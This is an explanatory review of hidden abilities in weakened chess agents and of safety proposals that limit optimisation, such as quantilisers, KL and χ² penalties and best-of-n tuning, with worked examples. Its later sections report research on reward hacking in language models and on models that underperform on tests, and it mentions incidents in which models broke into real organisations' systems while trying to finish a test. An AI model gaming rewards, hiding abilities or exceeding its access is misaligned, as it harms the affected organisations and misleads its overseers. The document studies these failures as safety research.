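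Roohi and colleagues also used game-playing agents to predict both figures before release. An agent's best attempts at a level could track the human results more closely than its average attempts did, so a studio that tests levels with agents can't assume that the average result is the best predictor of how people will do.

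## Does a weakened agent keep the abilities it does not show?

Ratings, match rates and players' opinions describe how an agent behaves. They don't show whether an agent that plays badly is unable to play better or has an ability it isn't using.

### What it means to have an ability

According to Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, a model has an ability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". An output counts as a try if aiming at the task is the best explanation for it, which doesn't assume that the model has intentions. One test is to change the input. If a model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" is adding, it should answer 58 when 23 becomes 24, and still answer 57 when the question is merely reworded. A model following an instruction to say 57 whatever the question would fail the test because it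 would still answer 57 when 23 becomes 24.

By this standard, when a network that predicts beginners' moves plays a blunder, it is predicting what a beginner would play, not failing to find the best move.

The definition also depends on what counts as part of the agent. Harding and Sharadin suggest including whatever stays fixed in every test. If a tester can give a chess engine more time, the engine is able to find any combination it would find with that extra time. If the same engine is built into a toy with a fixed time limit, the toy as a whole is unable to find combinations that take longer.

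### Absent and unused abilities in games

| How the agent is weak | Is the ability there? | What would bring it out |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained on weak play | Mostly not | A larger network or more training |
| Less search | Not during the game, but the program could produce it | More computing |
| Worse choice among evaluated moves | Yes | Switching off the choice rule |
| Network that takes a rating as input | Yes, at high ratings | A higher rating |

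The third row is the clearest case of unused ability. Stockfish's Skill Level leaves its evaluation intact, and the engine keeps searching after it has picked its move, so its latest scores may show that the move loses a rook. With top culling, the agent keeps learning strong rules while it plays weakly.

An engine that searches less never calculates what a longer search would have found, so that information isn't stored anywhere. More time would recover it only if time is what limits the engine. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, played Stockfish 16 at Skill Level 0 against copies of itself with longer time limits. With 0.1 seconds per move, it scored 45% over 1,000 games against a copy with ten seconds, a gap of about 35 Elo. The Skill Level setting was holding the engine back, so a tester who varied only the thinking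 time would wrongly conclude that it was close to its limit.

An agent that runs on a small network is the most likely to really lack the abilities it does not show, because no setting can turn its network into a larger one. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters on the same games, and the larger ones were stronger on every measure.

Training a network on weak players' games limits its strength less reliably than making the network small. Leela Chess Zero's *Human Sparring Networks* offers separate networks trained on human games, with approximate ratings from 1100 to 2200, but each rating holds only for a particular way of choosing moves. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024; not the Zhang group that built Allie) trained networks on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. When the networks almost always played their most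 likely move, those trained on the 1000 and 1300 games reached about 1500. The network trained on the 1500 games did not exceed the rating of its training games.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved, in a simplified model, that a network which samples moves in the proportions it learned can't outperform the best player it copied, because its average result is the average of the players' results. Always playing the most likely move instead filters out rare mistakes, as it seems to do for the weakest Maia networks. Randomness in the choice of move therefore hid part of the first two networks' strength.

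### Two explanations for Maia-2's blunders

Maia-2 uses one set of weights to predict human moves at different ratings. If it finds a move at 2000 but misses it at 1100, its weights can produce that move. But this doesn't show why it misses the move at 1100. The network may not represent that a piece is under attack, or it may represent the attack and still output a move that doesn't address it.

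*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested both explanations. The first is that the network's internal state contains less information about the position at low ratings. The second is that the information is present at every rating, but its influence on the move changes with the rating.

Researchers ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions at all 11 of its rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. They first selected 2.28 million positions in which Maia-2 switched from a worse move to the best one as the rating setting rose, and never switched back. They then kept only the 1,147,280 in which the move at the lowest setting cut the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

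To measure what the network represents, Jiao and colleagues defined 172 yes-or-no chess concepts that a program can check from the board alone. Of these, 128 test whether one side has a piece on a particular square with more attackers than defenders. The others cover king and queen safety, tactical patterns such as forks and pins, and features such as connected rooks. In 93.6% of the positions, the moves Maia-2 made at low ratings failed to handle at least one concept that its moves at high ratings handled correctly.

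### Reading the network's internal state

A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a concept from the numbers inside a network. Maia-2 summarises each position in 1,024 numbers, z₁ to z₁₀₂₄. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total x into a probability:

x = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

With only two numbers, 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and b = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the probe converts to an 82% chance that the concept is present. The formula is too simple to do much chess analysis, so high accuracy suggests that the network has already done that analysis.

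Jiao and colleagues trained a probe for each concept at each rating, after each of the network's two main processing blocks. Half the positions for each concept contained it, so guessing would have scored 50%. The probes averaged 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second, and accuracy barely changed with the rating. Probes trained at the highest rating scored about 93% at the lowest rating without any adjustment.

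Probes can detect missing knowledge. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) applied them to AlphaZero's network at different stages of training. Early in training, the probes predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position poorly, and their accuracy rose substantially only after 16,000 training steps. Maia-2 at low ratings doesn't resemble a half-trained network in this respect.

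But the 96% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. When Karvonen trained probes to identify what was on each square, they scored 99.6% on a trained network and about 75% on an untrained one. The untrained score was that high partly because many squares are empty. Jiao and colleagues don't report a comparison with an untrained network. Maia-2's design also makes stable results across ratings likely, because the model processes the board before the rating has any effect and carries the output forward. If a probe can already detect at that early stage that a piece is under attack, the rating can do little to obscure that information later.

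A probe also can't show that the network uses the information it finds, which may be left over from earlier processing (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Representation in large language models* (2025) warns that a probe's failure is poor evidence that information is absent.

### Recovering the better move

Jiao and colleagues therefore tried to get stronger moves out of the low-rated states. They first retrained only Maia-2's output layer, which converts the final 1,024 numbers into a score for each move and contains 8.2% of the network's parameters. They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, using the best move as the correct answer.

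Their other method, steering, changed Maia-2's internal state but not its weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the state as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They amplified up to 20 features associated with a concept, converted the list back into an internal state and let Maia-2 choose a move. As a control, they did the same with random features.

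The table shows how often each version found the best move in positions it had not trained on.

| Rating setting | Original | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
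| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The original network's low scores follow from how the researchers chose the positions. At the lowest setting, it gets every one wrong. The improvement from steering is still large, and the control shows that it didn't come merely from disturbing the network. Steering changed the probes' accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

Retraining might have taught the network something new instead of revealing what it already had. To check this, Jiao and colleagues trained the output layers only on states from the highest rating, then applied them to states from the lowest band. The layers still found the best move 80.0% of the time. The low-rated states must therefore contain most of the information these layers use, in nearly the same form as the high-rated states.

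### How far the result reaches

This is strong evidence for the second hypothesis in the positions tested, but the choice of positions favours that hypothesis. Jiao and colleagues left out every position that Maia-2 gets wrong at all ratings, and it may lack the ability in those positions. The result therefore doesn't show how much of Maia-2's weak play overall comes from unused ability.

The 172 concepts also describe only the current board. Weak players often fail to calculate several moves ahead, and Maia-2 may calculate ahead less at low ratings without any of these probes detecting it.

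Each retrained layer is also specialised, because it learned from positions in which the best move dealt with one particular concept, such as a threat to a piece on a certain square. On other concepts, the layers did worse than the original in every rating band except the lowest. Someone would have to know which concept mattered before choosing a layer, so the experiment hasn't produced a strong player from low-rated states.

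Retraining Maia-2's output layer compensates for a difference that arises earlier in the network, so it does not show what originally causes the blunders. The output layer is the same at every rating and does not take the rating as an input. The rating acts earlier, in the attention steps, where the network combines information from different parts of its description of the board.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, looked for that difference in Maia-3, the later network, by removing each of its 128 attention heads (the units that carry out these steps) in turn and measuring how much the score of a chosen move changed. The average of the heads' layer numbers, weighted by these changes, gives the typical depth of the processing behind the move. If layer 2 has an effect of 3 and layer 6 an effect of 1, the average is (2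 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3. If layer 6's effect grows to 3, the average rises to 4, even though layer 2 has the same effect as before.

As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth for moves that attack the king and queen at once increased by 0.52 to 0.88 layers, depending on the piece. One early head contributed about the same at every rating, while two later heads became four to eight times as influential for knight moves of this kind. Maia-3 therefore seems to rely less on specialised later processing at low ratings. This only partly fits the second hypothesis, because the network may also be computing less about the position. However, the two networks have different designs, and Litman measured influence on the move, not how much information was present.

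### What weak play proves

Suppose two agents each score 10% against the same player, one because it can't play better and the other because a rule for choosing moves weakens it. If their results follow the same pattern, a tester can't tell them apart by running more games and has to change the conditions. In Jiao and colleagues' positions, Maia-2 finds the best move 0% of the time at its lowest setting and 100% at its highest, so a test at one setting would be badly misleading about what the network can do.

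An ability can go unused even when nobody meant to weaken the agent. Karvonen trained a network to continue written records of chess games. It scored 69.6% against Stockfish's level 0 from the normal starting position, but only 16.7% when each game began with 20 random moves. Karvonen then took the network's average internal state in games between strong players, subtracted the average for weak players and added the difference to the network's calculations. This raised its score in the random positions to 43.2%. The random moves had probably led the network to predict the moves of weak players. A probe for the players' skill classified 99.4% of such games as low-rated.

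Developers can also make language models underperform on tests, but Jiao and colleagues caution that their chess results don't show that the mechanism is the same.

Reliable success is therefore much better evidence about an ability than failure is. Failure becomes more informative when it persists across different settings, with more computation, and after further training on the task. Even then, the tester may have missed the condition that matters, for example by giving Stockfish a hundred times longer to think while leaving it at level 0.

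## How do safety researchers propose to limit optimisation, and what have tests found?

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Safety researchers worry that the law also applies to proxy objectives.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* illustrates this with a program that gives one of three answers. The proxy score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that answer C has a lot of.

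| Answer | How often the program gives it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) points out that the proxy looks informative on the program's usual answers, where its correlation with true quality is 0.88, because A scores higher than B on both measures and C is rare. But a program that maximises the proxy always answers C, which lowers average quality from 0.74 to 0.40.

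A little optimisation helps. In best-of-n sampling, the program generates n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. C has the highest proxy score and each answer has a 2% chance of being C, so the program returns C with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| n | Chance of returning C | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
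| 16 | 28% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 99% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

True quality peaks at n = 4, but the proxy score keeps rising, so a designer who sees only the proxy has no reason to stop at n = 4.

### Mild optimisation

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) used the term "mild optimization" for the problem of designing an agent that achieves its goal pretty well and then stops, without spending more resources to find the best possible result.

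An agent with a limited goal may still put a great deal of effort into it. Taylor and colleagues describe an agent told to make only 1,000 paperclips, which uses every resource it has to make sure that it has made 1,000 and that its sensors are working. A satisficing agent may also accept an extreme option because it considers that option first, as a chess program examines its best moves first. If it needs a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips, that option may be to make as many as physically possible. An agent might also turn itself into a maximiser or hand the work to one.

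Taylor and colleagues mention capping the search depth of game-playing agents as an existing way to reduce optimisation. They add that many AI systems optimise mildly only because they lack resources and ability, so designers can rely on this mildness less as the systems improve.

### The quantiliser and its bound

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser in 2015. It picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by its objective. In the three-answer example with q = 0.5, the top half by proxy score consists of all of C's 2% and 48 of A's 49 percentage points. The quantiliser doubles these shares, so it answers C 4% of the time and A 96%. Average quality is 0.88, higher than with best-of-n sampling at any n. With q = 0.1, the chance of C rises to 20% and quality falls to 0.80. With q = 0.02, the quantiliser always answers C.

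The main attraction of a quantiliser is that it limits hidden harm. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser, and c(a) any non-negative measure of harm that the objective leaves out.

1. The quantiliser keeps the best actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution, and drops the rest.
2. It divides the probabilities it keeps by q, so that they add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before: Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.
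3. Since c(a) is never negative, multiplying both sides by it gives Q(a) × c(a) ≤ D(a) × c(a) / q.
4. Adding this up over all the actions shows that the quantiliser's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution.

The designer doesn't need to know how much harm each answer does. If answer C does 1 unit of harm and the others do none, the expected harm under the base distribution is 0.02, and with q = 0.5 the bound is 0.04, which is exactly the quantiliser's expected harm.

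Taylor also proved that no other method offers a better guarantee of this kind. If an agent makes some action t times as likely, and all the hidden cost lies on that action, the agent's expected cost is t times the base cost. Among agents that keep t at or below 1/q, the quantiliser gets the highest proxy score, because it makes the best-scoring actions as likely as the limit allows.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound. An action can be chosen only if it appears among the n samples, so it becomes at most n times as likely, and the expected cost is at most n times the base cost. In the example, best-of-4 returns C 7.8% of the time, just under the limit of 8%.

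### What the bound needs

The bound is useful only if the base distribution is very safe. Suppose each human decision has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that does a million units of harm. The expected harm per decision is 1 unit, and a quantiliser with q = 0.001 could raise it to 1,000.

The base distribution must also contain good enough actions. If only one human action in a billion would solve the task, q has to be about one in a billion, and the bound then allows almost anything. Taylor and colleagues considered this the main problem with quantilisers. They need a base distribution in which a random action is safe and a random action from the top 1% is likely to succeed.

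The argument assumes that the harm from an action doesn't depend on how often agents take it. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement of Taylor's work, uses the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without caring whether it causes a crash. A trade that people make once in a thousand decisions may be harmless at that rate. A quantiliser with q = 0.001 could make it every time, and thousands of copies doing so might crash the market. The cost c(a) would then be higher for the quantiliser than for the base distribution, and step 4 would fail.

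Step 3 fails if hidden effects can be good as well as bad. For example, if people choose equally often between an action with a hidden harm of 100 and one with a hidden benefit of 100, the average hidden effect is zero. But a quantiliser with q = 0.5 whose objective favours the harmful action takes it every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only an agent that copies the base distribution exactly has any guarantee. If the harm has a limit but the benefit doesn't, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure maximisation.

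Quantilisers are also hard to build. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one participant described training one as an open problem.

### Sequences of decisions

An agent that quantilises each of ten decisions with q = 0.5 can make a particular ten-step plan 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If the harm from each step doesn't depend on the other steps, the expected total harm still at most doubles. But if ten harmless purchases together make a bomb, the agent could be 1,024 times as likely to buy all ten. Quantilising whole plans would limit the increase to a factor of 2, but a long task has far too many plans to rank.

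A third approach is to limit how often the agent reaches each situation. It chooses the behaviour that maximises

average reward − η × (largest ratio of the agent's visits to the base distribution's visits),

where η sets how much the agent gives up for safety. The largest ratio matters because all the hidden cost might lie in that one situation. If the base distribution spends 1% of its time there and the agent 5%, a penalty of 100 costs the base distribution 1 on average and the agent 5. In an environment with a manageable number of known situations, standard methods (linear programming) can find the best behaviour efficiently.

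### Aiming for a range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) replaces the goal of maximising with a range of acceptable average results, called an aspiration set, which the user specifies. The set can cover several quantities at once, such as buying ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each.

When an agent has a target for a single quantity, such as an average total of 5, it first works out the lowest and highest average totals it could reach after each action.

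1. It picks any action it likes, perhaps for safety reasons. This one can lead to totals between 7 and 12, of which 7 is the closest to 5.
2. It picks a second action that errs in the other direction. This one can lead to totals between 0 and 3, of which 3 is the closest.
3. It chooses between them with equal probability, because 7 and 3 average 5, and then aims for the total that goes with the chosen action.

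If the first action could instead lead to totals between 2 and 12, the agent could take it and keep aiming for 5, which is 30% of the way up that range. After the environment responds, the agent aims 30% of the way up the range that remains. If the two possible responses are equally likely and leave ranges of 0 to 8 and 4 to 16, the agent aims for 2.4 or 7.6, which again average 5.

Dima and colleagues proved that this method always meets the aspiration on average if the aspiration is achievable and the agent's model of the environment is correct. The total can still vary widely, since an average of 5 could mean 0 half the time and 10 the other half. The researchers therefore suggest using the freedom in step 1 to prefer actions that make the total more predictable, stay close to a default pattern of behaviour, or avoid situations from which a malfunction could cause great disorder. They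 advise against minimising any of these risks outright, because that would bring back the optimisation they want to avoid. Instead, the agent chooses at random, with safer actions more likely to be chosen.

Critics reply that an agent doesn't need to maximise anything to be dangerous. An agent whose goal is to make only a few trillion paperclips may still try to stop people from switching it off. Supporters of aspiration-based designs agree that a modest target isn't enough, so they also want explicit safety criteria. Dima and colleagues tested how quickly part of their method runs in small random environments, but they didn't test whether it prevents harm when the goal is flawed.

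### Carey's tests in game environments

Carey tested quantilisers on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | Distance to the right | Finishing quickly | 901 |
| Hopper: move a one-legged robot | Forward lean of the ankle | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 |

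For each task, Carey trained a maximiser by reinforcement learning on the proxy, an imitator on all the demonstrations, and quantilisers on the top 50%, 25%, 10% and 1% of demonstrations ranked by proxy reward. Carey trained each agent five times.

The maximisers exploited the flaw in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent bounced the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. The quantilisers got more true reward than the maximisers in every task, but they seldom beat plain imitation. In Hopper, only the quantiliser with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilisers did somewhat worse.

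The theory's guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, because the hidden effect there could only be a penalty. Quantilisation may have worked best in Hopper because people whose robots leaned forward also tended to do well on the true reward. The amount of data could matter too, since the top 1% contains about 38 demonstrations in Hopper but only four in Video Pinball, too few for a network to learn much. These results support limiting optimisation when the reward is flawed, but they give little reason to prefer quantilisation to simple imitation.

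### Overoptimised reward models

Developers of language models often use a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, as a proxy for human judgement. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as this optimisation gets stronger. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

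They measured the distance d between the optimised model and the original as the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the true score followed

d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the proxy model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, or about the best of 150 samples. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, d × (α − β × ln d) fitted better.

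Larger proxy models and more training data raised the peak true score, although training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely helped. A larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one. Adding a KL penalty for departing from the original model had about the same effect on the true score as stopping training early. The researchers cautioned that this result may depend on their training settings.

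Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that performance also rises and then falls with these methods, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits the results well.

Random errors in the proxy don't fully explain the fall in the true score. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy score is real. The true score should therefore keep rising. Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must follow a different distribution or that something other than noise was involved.

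### When a KL penalty fails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome can depend on how common extreme errors are. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large errors are rare but not extremely rare. For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². If a language model learns to produce such errors with probability 10/t, its average proxy score rises by at least about 10, whatever t is. The table also shows a light-tailed case, in which the chance of an error larger than t is e⁻ᵗ.

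| Size of error, t | How often the model produces it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, the model can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no KL penalty by behaving normally nearly all the time and rarely producing an answer with an enormous, undeserved score. Its true performance may be no better than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes true performance rise without limit.

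Picking at random among all the actions that score above a threshold doesn't avoid the problem. If the errors in the scores have a heavy enough tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the agent's true performance back down to the base average.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two reward models. Scores for ordinary language-model answers were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also searched for text with extreme scores. If a model produced the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, for a KL divergence of 13. Catastrophic Goodhart was therefore unlikely with these reward models. But the errors probably depend on answer quality, in which case the optimistic proof doesn't apply either. Capping the reward would rule out the catastrophic case.

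### Penalising unusual situations

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observed that designers choose a proxy because it works for ordinary behaviour. They therefore defined a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under a base distribution, and reward hacking as optimising such a proxy until the true reward falls below its starting level.

With a correlation of r, they proved that

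true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r,

where each gain is in standard deviations of the reward under the base distribution. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average, over the agent's behaviour, of how many times as often the agent does something as the base distribution does, minus 1. For the quantiliser with q = 0.5 in the three-answer example, χ² is 0.96 and the proxy gain is 0.98. The formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.58 standard deviations, which puts average quality at 0.83 or higher. The actual figure is 0.88. An agent that always answers C has a χ² of 49 and gets no guarantee of improvement, although its KL divergence is only 3.9.

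Laidlaw and colleagues applied the χ² penalty to the situations an agent reaches as well as to its actions. In one of their simulations, an agent gives insulin to a diabetic patient, and the proxy reward includes the cost of the insulin. Doses that are each only slightly smaller than usual can leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising unusual glucose levels therefore discourages this behaviour much more than penalising unusual doses.

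The table shows the median true reward from five training runs in each of five tests. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Agent | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Watering robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
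| Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the traffic agent learned to block motorway on-ramps. This raised the average speed of all the cars, even though those on the ramps never moved. Both penalties prevented the worst failures. The χ² penalty had a clear advantage in the glucose and watering tests but hardly any in the chatbot test, where penalising situations and penalising actions are equivalent.

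These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers identified from the true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength another way, and the way the theory suggests would require estimating r.

### Safer ways to pick the best answer

Several groups have since tried to make best-of-n sampling safer. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under common assumptions, true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best n, which their method, HedgeTune, finds from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. In the three-answer example, HedgeTune would choose n = 4.

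Khalaf and colleagues also studied two gentler versions of best-of-n. One chooses among the n answers by softmax. The other draws n at random from a Poisson distribution, which gives nearly the same results as the ideal KL-penalised model without retraining.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n sampling suffers from reward hacking when n is large. They designed an alternative that allows for uncertainty in the reward and proved that its performance doesn't get worse as n grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also takes a pessimistic approach, by subtracting a penalty from the scores of uncertain answers. In the three-answer example, C leads A by only 0.02, so even a small penalty on C for being unusual would put A first. The same penalty could also reject an answer that is unusual because it is better than the others.

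Another option is to combine several reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proved that a good combination reduces reward hacking, but that hacking persists if the models share errors. It also found that best-of-n sampling gets close to the highest reward possible for a given KL divergence. Best-of-n therefore optimises a proxy efficiently, whether or not the proxy is sound.

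All these methods assume that the proxy is reliable near the model's usual behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) worked through a case with five possible outputs and two different proxies. With one proxy, unrestricted optimisation raised the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67 and then lowered it to 0.40, while a method that limited how far the outputs could shift ended at 0.60. With the other proxy, the true reward fell from the start under both unrestricted optimisation and best-of-n sampling. Restricting the optimisation didn't necessarily help, because this proxy was already badly wrong about outputs close to the model's usual ones.

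### How hard to train

Reinforcement learning with a flawed reward doesn't always lead to hacking. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), most of the unmodified language models tested had little tendency to hack at first and could still benefit from training on an imperfect reward. Many learned to hack if they had first trained on examples that included hacking, and the share of such examples strongly affected the outcome. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever hacked, even after training on these examples.

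Training can also create new failures. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared image-and-text models before and after reinforcement learning on exploitable rewards. The gains in proxy reward came disproportionately from answers that a more reliable check rejected.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), cutting the training set to a fifth of its size made reward hacking appear sooner, so using less data is not a safe way to limit training.

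Developers may be able to predict when hacking will start. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of a model's sampled attempts involve it. In coding tasks, the same initial model followed very different paths depending on settings such as the learning rate and the order of tasks. A lightweight simulator predicted the onset before training began, with a median error of 11.3%. A developer could use such a forecast to choose safer settings or to stop training before the predicted onset.

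In 2026, some AI safety writers argued that companies should use less reinforcement learning, or at least easier tasks. Models learn fastest from tasks at the edge of their ability, which they might solve once in 64 attempts. The writers suspect that training on such hard tasks makes models pursue a good score at the expense of every other aim, including honesty and avoiding harm. They cite incidents that year in which models broke into real organisations' systems while trying to complete a test. They propose training on tasks that a model solves about once in four attempts, and accepting somewhat lower performance.

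One reply is that users value this persistence, so companies are unlikely to give it up voluntarily. When someone asked a model how an obscure video game mechanic worked, and nobody online knew, it found the game's decompiled code, downloaded 84 megabytes of it and worked out the answer. Others think the difficulty of the tasks matters less than how much of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating people. Reinforcement learning rewards a high score by any means, while imitation at least produces human kinds of faults.

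Another objection is that a company could make up for easier tasks by training on more of them. Suppose an easy task adds a tenth as much ability as a hard one. If it also adds a tenth as much misbehaviour, training on ten times as many easy tasks would produce the same ability and the same misbehaviour. If it adds only a hundredth as much, the same ability would come with a tenth of the misbehaviour. Nobody in the debate had measured these rates. To settle the question, researchers would have to train some models on easy tasks and others on hard tasks until they were equally able, then compare how often they hack.

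## Do the methods used in games carry over to safety?

A small example shows how differently the limits from games and the safety proposals handle the same flaw in an objective.

### One harmful action in a hundred

An agent chooses among 100 actions that people take equally often, so each has a probability of 1% under the base distribution. The proxy objective gives the actions scores from 1 to 100. One action does 1,000 units of hidden harm and the others do none, so an agent that copies people does 10 units of harm per decision on average. The table shows two cases, one where the harmful action has the highest proxy score and one where it has the 20th highest.

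| Method | Average proxy score | Expected harm, harmful action 1st | Expected harm, harmful action 20th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy people | 50.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Maximise | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Examine ten actions at random, take the best | 91.8 | 100 | 13 |
| Choose almost evenly among the top four | about 98.5 | about 250 | 0 |
| KL penalty, λ = 10 | 90.5 | 95 | 14 |
| Quantiliser, q = 10% | 95.5 | 100 | 0 |
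| Quantiliser, q = 25% | 88 | 40 | 40 |
| Satisficer that accepts 81 or more | 81 to 100 | 0 to 1,000 | 0 to 1,000 |
| Top culling: drop the top ten, choose evenly among the rest | 45.5 | 0 | 11 |

The fourth row roughly describes Stockfish at Skill Level 0. The satisficer's harm depends on how it chooses among the 20 acceptable actions. If it examines the highest-scoring actions first, it takes the top one. If it chooses the lowest acceptable score, much as Minibal does, it takes the 20th. If it picks uniformly at random, the expected harm is 50 in both cases. An agent that adjusts to its opponent moves up and down the ranking, so its harm depends on how well the opponent is doing.

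Top culling does best in the first harm column and maximising in the second, but a designer who knew which column applied could simply remove the harmful action. A designer who doesn't know has to consider the worst position the harmful action could have. Top culling also does well by this standard, with a worst case of 11, but it scores lower on the proxy than the people in the base distribution, so the designer would do better to copy them. The 10% quantiliser has the same worst case as examining ten random actions, and a higher score.

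### Why quantilisers keep the top

A quantiliser could leave out the most extreme actions, if those are the suspicious ones, and choose between, say, the 90th and 99th percentiles. In the example, it would drop the top action and choose evenly among the next nine. If the top action is the harmful one, this removes all the harm. If the harmful action is fifth, the expected harm rises from 100 to 111, because each remaining action now has a one-in-nine chance of being chosen. Either way, the average score falls slightly, from 95.5 to 95. An agent that always took the tenth action would do 1,000 units of harm if that action were the harmful one, and none otherwise.

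*When to use quantilization* explains that the guarantee depends on the largest factor by which the agent makes any action more likely than it is among people. An agent that gives each action a bonus for being common among people and then maximises the total also does badly by this measure, because it still settles on one action. A KL penalty applies to the agent's probabilities as a whole, so the best solution is a mixture of actions.

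Leaving out the highest-scoring actions can make sense if the designer knows more about the proxy's errors. If those errors grow quickly towards the extreme, doing so can improve the guarantee. A designer who knew the exact distribution of errors could even calculate the best percentile and have the agent always act there, although a small mistake about rare, large errors could change the answer considerably. But leaving out the top actions may also remove ones the agent needs. Finding a cure for cancer, for example, requires doing something people seldom do, and the designer may have excluded it.

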